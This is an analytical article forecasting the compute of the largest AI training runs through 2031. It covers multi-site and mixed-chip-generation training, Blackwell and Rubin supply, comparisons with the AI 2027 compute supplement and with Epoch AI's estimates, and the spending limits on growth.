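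To test whether separate clusters could be combined for one training run, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run with 51,000 GB200 racks at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with spare capacity and connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. At 30% utilisation, the racks would perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million updates, one every five seconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to cross the network. If links between neighboring sites carry 6 million gigabits per second, a full exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most 5% to the length of the run.

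Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion it estimates for the buildings. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond some size, extra text in a batch hardly improves the update. Epoch's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation from published research, and DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches that small, an update would come about every 0.27 seconds, and the exchanges could make the run 80% longer. Faster links would help, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would add 9%.

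Splitting a two-gigawatt Rubin system across sites is also feasible, according to a forum estimate. The sites would need between 4 and 70 pairs of optical fibers, depending on the precision of the results they exchange, and long-distance cables contain hundreds of pairs. However, a company that isn't already a large cloud provider may struggle to get that capacity at short notice, so a developer that wants to add a late cluster to a run has to arrange the fiber well before the chips arrive.

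According to Epoch, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data center buildings, and NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power there, because long links add points of failure and require permits in many places. It expects them to spread runs over several sites once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

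### One run on mixed generations

Linking Plan B's clusters also means combining Blackwell and Rubin chips. If each cluster receives a third of every batch, the Rubin clusters finish early and wait for the Blackwell cluster. Together, the three do only 3 units a month, the same as Plan A's all-Blackwell clusters. To reach the full 6 units, the developer has to give the Blackwell cluster a sixth of each batch and each Rubin cluster five-twelfths. Epoch's design also divides batches by each site's speed, although all its sites have the same chips.

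The same problem arises when a developer splits the model itself into a pipeline, because the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline. Faster chips therefore need to hold more of the model's layers, if they have enough memory. In *Tangram*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) calculated that having two kinds of GPU in a 512-GPU cluster, instead of one, multiplies the number of possible arrangements of the work for a 40-layer model by about 10 trillion.

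Tangram relies on the fact that companies buy chips in bulk, which leaves them with large groups of identical GPUs. It plans the work within each group as if the other groups didn't exist, then joins the groups into a pipeline with balanced stages. Tao and colleagues report training speeds up to 2.3 times those achieved with earlier planning software for mixed clusters. This best-case gain shows how much speed a poor division of work can waste, but it doesn't mean that mixed clusters outperform uniform ones.

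Slow machines can delay training even when all the chips are from the same generation. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that 42.5% of the training jobs it studied ran at least 10% slower because of slow machines.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested by Google, that avoids most of the waiting. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. A central program regularly collects parts of these copies, merges them and sends the result back. The program doesn't have to wait for every learner, and it gives more weight to those that have processed more text.

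They tried this with eight learners, four on each of two types of Google TPU. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation in speed. The table gives average benchmark scores for the resulting models:

| Merging rule | Share of time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
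| Merge as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one is ready and a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging immediately kept every chip busy but produced a worse model. Waiting briefly before each merge let more learners join it, which restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

The gap between Blackwell and Rubin is much larger than 18%, but a developer can choose the size of each learner. In Plan B, it could divide the two Rubin clusters into five learners, each as fast as the whole Blackwell cluster.

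The method also lets a developer add chips during a run. In another test, doubling the number of learners for half of the run's total compute cut the training time to 75% of the original, exactly as expected if the learners' speeds add up. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips saved no time, because the time spent bringing them in and exchanging more data cancelled the gain.

The links can be far slower than in Epoch's design. According to Douillard's summary of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard also points out that new chips don't arrive everywhere at once, so a company that can train across chip generations doesn't have to wait for a whole site to be upgraded.

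All of these models are small. The test with two types of TPU used a 2-billion-parameter model, and the largest run in the paper's failure tests took about 3e22 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in Epoch's 10-gigawatt run. Until a developer reports a frontier run on mixed chip generations, a forecast of the largest run should start from the biggest well-linked cluster of one generation and treat the rest of the fleet as a possible addition.

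## Forecasts of training compute through 2031

Forecasting the largest training run in a given year requires estimating how much power a developer will give it and which chips will use that power. Some forecasters assign a chip generation to each year, and others assume that chips improve smoothly.

### A forecast for each year's models

The 2026 forum estimate used earlier for chips per gigawatt also forecasts the largest pretraining run behind each year's models. It assumes FP8 precision, 40% utilisation and three months of training on hardware that a leading developer has at the end of the previous year.

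| Models of | Developer's total power | Power for the largest run | Chips | Compute in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium2 | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2e29 |

The formula for training compute reproduces the rows for 2028 and 2029:

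**2028: 3 × 800,000 dies × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 1.9e28 FLOP**

**2029: 5 × 580,000 dies × 8.75e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 7.9e28 FLOP**

The 2031 row is less certain because the forecaster had to guess Feynman's speed. He assumes 14e15 FLOP/s per die and 30% more power than Rubin, which allows 450,000 dies per gigawatt.

In this series, a chip generation enters the largest training run about two years after it first ships. The volume lag accounts for much of the delay. The forecaster also expects developers to serve large models on their newest systems, which have the most memory. At the end of 2029, for example, 11 GW of new Feynman systems would take over that work and free 7 GW of Rubin for training. A developer that instead used its newest chips for its largest training run would get Rubin's and Feynman's gains sooner.

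Separating power from chips shows where the growth comes from:

| Step | Growth in compute | From more power | From better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | 5x | 3.3x | 1.5x |
| 2027 to 2028 | 3x | 3x | none |
| 2028 to 2029 | 4.2x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 2029 to 2030 | 1.4x | 1.4x | none |
| 2030 to 2031 | 2x | 1.6x | 1.2x |

Over the five years, compute grows about 170-fold. Power grows 37-fold and computing per gigawatt only 4.7-fold, so the forecast depends mainly on how much power developers get. Compute grows about 4x a year until 2029 and 1.65x a year after that. Power growth slows a year before compute growth does, but Rubin's arrival offsets this in the 2029 row.

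The largest run uses close to 30% of the developer's power in most years. This is plausible because the earlier estimates imply that GPT-4.5 used 19% to 48% of OpenAI's average computing speed in 2024.

The 2026 row may be too low. Anthropic's Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to perform 2.9e27 FLOP in three months. The forecaster thinks training Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took 1.3e27 FLOP, but this is an outsider's guess.

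### Rubin instead of Blackwell in 2028

If the developer had 3 GW of Rubin for its 2028 model instead of 3 GW of Blackwell, the run would reach about 4.8e28 FLOP, 2.5 times the forecast. In BF16, using Rubin would raise compute only from 9.4e27 to 1.1e28 FLOP.

Supply is the main obstacle. According to the forum estimate, 3 GW is about 12,000 racks, or a year of NVIDIA's worldwide Rubin shipments at the December 2026 pace. If Rubin grew to half of NVIDIA's output, NVIDIA would ship that many in two and a half months, but one developer still couldn't expect to get them all.

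Smaller amounts of Rubin look feasible. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the AI start-up Thinking Machines announced a deal with NVIDIA in March 2026 for at least a gigawatt of Rubin systems, with deployment planned for early 2027. If a start-up can get that much on time, a leading developer probably can too. About 1.2 GW of Rubin would provide as much FP8 compute as the 3 GW of Blackwell, so the forecast for 2028 could be too low even if Rubin remains scarce.

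Rubin could also make up for construction delays. The developer's total power roughly triples during 2027 in this series, so a six-month delay to all its construction would leave about 1.8 GW for the run instead of 3 GW. With Rubin, the run would still reach 2.8e28 FLOP, about 50% more than the original forecast.

The 2028 model also depends on a new product, the Kyber rack. The forecaster gives the model 240 trillion parameters at 30x sparsity, which assumes that enough Kyber racks are running to serve it. Kyber has reportedly been delayed into 2028, so a developer might have to serve the model on four ordinary Rubin racks, which can hold at most 83 trillion parameters. By the forecaster's method, a model with the same training compute but 8x sparsity would have about 75 trillion parameters, so it would just fit. The delay would leave raw compute unchanged but could reduce effective compute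 by up to half.

He estimates that effective compute grows about 20-fold from the 2026 model to the 2028 model. Raw compute grows 15-fold and higher sparsity could double that, but a shortage of training text offsets some of the gain. From 2028 to 2031, raw compute grows another 11-fold with no further gain from sparsity, and the text shortage worsens from 4.5x to 15x.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

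*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate much of their own research during 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated how many chips the world would make, what share the leading company would get and how that company would use them.

Dean described Rubin GPUs as "projected to enter mass production in late 2026" and expected their use to peak in 2027 and 2028. He noted that he hadn't yet incorporated further details NVIDIA had since announced about Rubin. The dates have held up well so far, with the first revenue shipments in August 2026.

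Rubin arrived about when Dean expected, but his estimate of its speed was less accurate. He expected 6e15 FLOP/s for training in 16-bit formats, 2.4 times Blackwell's speed, from larger dies, a better manufacturing process and other improvements. NVIDIA rates it at 4e15, a third below his forecast and only 1.6 times Blackwell's speed. Speed usually doubles in FP8, so his forecast implies 12e15 FLOP/s for training in that format. The actual figure is 17.5e15, almost 50% higher.

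The supplement gives these training runs for the leading company, with the size of its fleet calculated from Dean's global total and company share:

| Model | Training period | Fleet, in H100-equivalents | Share used for training | Compute in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 0.6 million | 40% | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 1.6 million | 40% | 4e27 |
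| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 5.3 million | 36% | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 9.6 million | 24% | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 14.4 million | 20% | 1e28 more |

Agent-2 finishes training before many Rubin clusters could be running, so its compute hardly depends on Rubin. Dean expected no large pretraining runs in 2027. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are mostly the model trained in 2026 with further training, such as reinforcement learning. A Rubin delay would mainly reduce the compute available for that further training and for research.

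The supplement's production figures indicate roughly how large that reduction would be. Dean expected chipmakers to produce 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If the average chip that year were no better than in 2026, the same silicon area would yield 41 million, and the world's total at the end of 2027 would be about 80 million instead of 100 million.

His fleet forecasts have been close to later estimates. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company to average 1 million during 2025, close to the 900,000 calculated earlier for OpenAI, and 4 million during 2026. If OpenAI's computing speed quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI suggests it could, the company will average about 3.8 million that year.

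The training runs in Dean's forecast look too large. Agent-0 reaches 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, but Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released that February, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and the top of its range for GPT-4.5 is 5.6e26. For models released in early 2026, the forum estimate is 1.3e27 FLOP in FP8, which corresponds to about 6.5e26 in BF16, a sixth of Agent-1's compute.

That comparison is partly unfair, because Dean's totals include training after pretraining, which he put at half of all training compute in 2025. For pretraining alone, the gap with the forum estimate is about threefold. Dean's runs also last much longer than three months. Agent-2 trains for almost a year, longer than the limit of about nine months that Epoch AI calculated for 2027. So even with accurate chip dates and fleet sizes, a forecast can overstate the compute of the largest run by assuming that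 it uses too much of the fleet for too long.

### The pause forecast in 2025

The forecaster behind the 2026 series argued in a 2025 forum discussion of *AI 2027* that its smooth compute curve left out a gap between the Blackwell and Rubin chip generations. He expected OpenAI's site in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026, using about a gigawatt. He thought a company would stop at roughly that size and wait, because a better chip was due soon. Its training compute would then stay flat for some months in late 2026 and early 2027, while it built the next data centers.

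He forecast at most 1e28 FLOP in BF16, or 2e28 in FP8, for models in late 2026. This ceiling was generous, because the 2 GW of Blackwell it assumed would need nearly five months at 40% utilisation to reach 1e28 in BF16. For late 2027, he thought developers using 1 to 4 GW of Rubin were very unlikely to exceed 1e28 to 4e28 in BF16, or 3e28 to 1e29 in FP8.

His 2026 series is far below both ceilings. The 2026 model is trained with 1.3e27 FLOP in FP8, a fifteenth of the ceiling, and the 2027 model with 6e27, a fifth of the low end of the range for late 2027. If these later figures are right, the ceilings were valid upper limits, but the forecast had developers training on Blackwell and Rubin too early.

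The later series also has no pause between Blackwell and Rubin, although the forecaster had originally expected developers to hold back because better chips were coming. Developers instead build with the chips they can get, adding Blackwell chips until they have 3 GW of them for one run. The largest run first uses Rubin for the 2029 models. Growth is slowest in 2030, when the new model uses the same chip generation as its predecessor.

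Growth in the size of individual data centers appears to be pausing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts that also covers data centers, forecasts that no site will have meaningfully more capacity than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

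This fits the timing of the 2025 forecast but doesn't confirm its explanation. Large sites take longer to build, which could produce a gap between records even if nobody were waiting for Rubin. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts typical construction times for clusters like Colossus 1 at one to two years, although Colossus 1 itself took only 122 days. Very large data centers take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 GW, may take four to five.

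Growth in the scale of pretraining had already paused once, after GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons: companies had to build more data centers before they could scale up again, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A three-month run of 1e27 FLOP in BF16 needs about 320,000 H100s, most of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The efficiency gains are harder to include in a forecast based on chips and power, because a developer with enough hardware for a larger run may choose not to do one.

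### When budgets stop growing

For the longer run, the same forecaster separates growth in computing into growth in spending and growth in what a dollar buys. He starts with the largest training systems:

| Year | Training system | Cost to build | Compute of one run in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s | | 2e25 FLOP |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | $4 to $5 billion | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs | $22 to $35 billion | 4e27 |

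Every two years, compute grew about 14-fold and the cost of the system about sixfold. Better price-performance supplied the rest, roughly 2.2x:

**growth in compute ≈ growth in budget × growth in price-performance**

Another sixfold increase would bring the cost to about $150 billion in 2028, and one more to $900 billion in 2030. The forecaster considers the 2028 figure barely plausible. Spending would have to stop growing this fast before 2030 unless AI became extraordinarily profitable or companies pooled their money.

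If each new system costs the same as the last, compute grows only 2.2x every two years. A 14-fold increase then takes 6.7 years instead of two, so growth is about 3.3 times slower. Growth of 2.2x every two years is about 1.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49x. If price-performance grew only 1.4x a year, growth in compute would be 3.9 times slower.

The trend also depends on number format. In a second forum calculation, the BF16 compute of systems from 2022 to 2026 grew about 12-fold every two years. If developers used BF16 in 2022, FP8 in 2024 and FP4 in 2026, the growth was 24-fold every two years. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits, so a forecast that extends the 24-fold trend relies on a gain that will soon run out.

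A developer's total fleet would slow down more gradually than its largest new system, because old chips keep working. Suppose spending has been rising fast enough for computing speed to grow 3.7x a year, then stays flat while price-performance improves 1.49x a year. If the developer retires no chips, its fleet still grows 2.1x in the first year and 1.8x in the second, before slowing towards 1.49x. The developer could use some of this growth for larger training runs if it can link sites of different ages.

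Money now spent on construction could also go to chips. In a 2025 estimate, the buildings, power equipment and cooling in Abilene cost about $15 billion, on top of $27 billion for racks and networks. The forecaster thinks construction costs could leave developers with about 30% less compute until 2030, and that they would gradually catch up once they could put new chips in existing buildings. Those buildings would have to be able to power and cool the newer racks.

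Budgets still appeared to be growing in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even at 3x a year, spending would grow ninefold in two years, faster than the sixfold growth in the table. However, these figures cover all compute, not just the largest training system.

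The world's supply of chips could also limit developers. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that hold 20% of global computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than chip production. For the companies to keep growing at 4x, total spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

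The slowdown may therefore come even if investors remain willing to pay. The 2026 forum series reaches a similar result from its power estimates, which imply that compute will grow 1.65x a year after 2029. Two forum participants agreed on growth of about 1.55x a year up to 2045, provided no major AI breakthrough changes the economics. One based this estimate on slowly rising investment and better price-performance, and the other on growing chip production and better chips.

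### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. Epoch AI was estimating what the industry could build, not whether companies would choose to pay for it.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
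| Power across many sites, 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency limits training compute because each update to a model takes some minimum time, however many chips a developer adds. Epoch expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

The power calculation starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP and trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, with 27 MW of installed capacity. A run of 2e29 is 5,000 times larger. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that FP8 would double their speed, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

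**27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW**

The fourfold improvement in chips comes from a smooth trend of 1.28x a year that doesn't model individual chip generations. It is still close to the 3.8x gain in FP8 compute per gigawatt from Hopper to Rubin. Blackwell provides about 1.5 times as much as Hopper, and Rubin 2.5 times as much as Blackwell. A smooth trend can therefore work well for 2030, even though it would be inaccurate for the years just before and after Rubin enters training.

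Epoch's 2e29 FLOP is nearly twice the forum estimate's figure for 2030, mostly because Epoch's training run is longer. It would last about seven months, three times as long as Llama's. Over seven months, the forum estimate's 7 GW of Rubin would do about 2.6e29 FLOP, and 6 GW would do about 2.3e29.

The two forecasts also arrive at similar amounts of power for the largest training run, but they assume different fleet sizes and devote different shares of the fleet to that run. Epoch expected the United States to have about 30 GW of AI data centers by 2030, with a third belonging to the largest company. That company could use 80% of its 10 GW for one run, or 8 GW. In the forum estimate, a developer has 28 GW at the end of 2029 but uses only a quarter of it, or 7 GW, for its largest run. If a developer with Epoch's 10 GW fleet also used only a quarter, its largest run would have 2.5 GW.

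Later evidence suggests that the 2024 study underestimated how large chip fleets would become. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 GW that year, it will have more power than the study projected for the largest company in 2030.

Epoch AI has become more cautious about how quickly training runs will lengthen. In its later forecast of power demand, it says that past growth in run length of 26% to 50% a year seems less sustainable now that many runs exceed 100 days. It expects growth of 10% to 20% a year through 2030 and warns that limits on run length could slow the growth of training compute. If the 6 GW run lasted only three months, it would perform about 8e28 FLOP instead of 2e29.

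Epoch AI has not become more pessimistic about training compute in 2030. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models that year will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was written, and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the largest models when the report was written used 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP, the largest in 2030 would use 3e29 to 6e29 FLOP. The projection extends the current trend, so it would be too high if budget growth or construction slowed.

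### Which assumptions matter most

The forum series is detailed enough to test one assumption at a time. Each row below changes only one:

| Assumption | 2028 model | 2029 model | 2030 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.9e28 FLOP | 7.9e28 | 1.1e29 |
| Training in BF16 | 9.4e27 | 1.8e28 | 2.5e28 |
| Chips one generation older | 1.3e28 | 3.1e28 | 4.4e28 |
| Half the share of the fleet | 9.4e27 | 4.0e28 | 5.5e28 |
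| Six-month run | 3.7e28 | 1.6e29 | 2.2e29 |
| NVIDIA's count of Rubin chips per gigawatt | 1.9e28 | 1.1e29 | 1.5e29 |

For 2029 and 2030, the number format affects the forecast more than any other assumption in the table. Using BF16 instead of FP8 would reduce compute by a factor of 4.4, while having to train on Blackwell because Rubin came too late would reduce it by a factor of 2.5. The forecaster chose FP8 partly because NVIDIA designed Rubin to favor it. That design is reasonable evidence of what customers want, but it doesn't show that the largest runs will work in FP8.

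A Rubin delay of a few months should have little effect on the forum series, in which more than two years pass between the chip's first shipments and its first use in a largest run. The 2025 forecast left much less time, with Rubin clusters ready by early 2027 for models later that year, so a six-month delay could have pushed those models into 2028. Epoch's figure for 2030 depends on the average rate of improvement over six years, so one late generation would matter only if the next one did not make up the delay.
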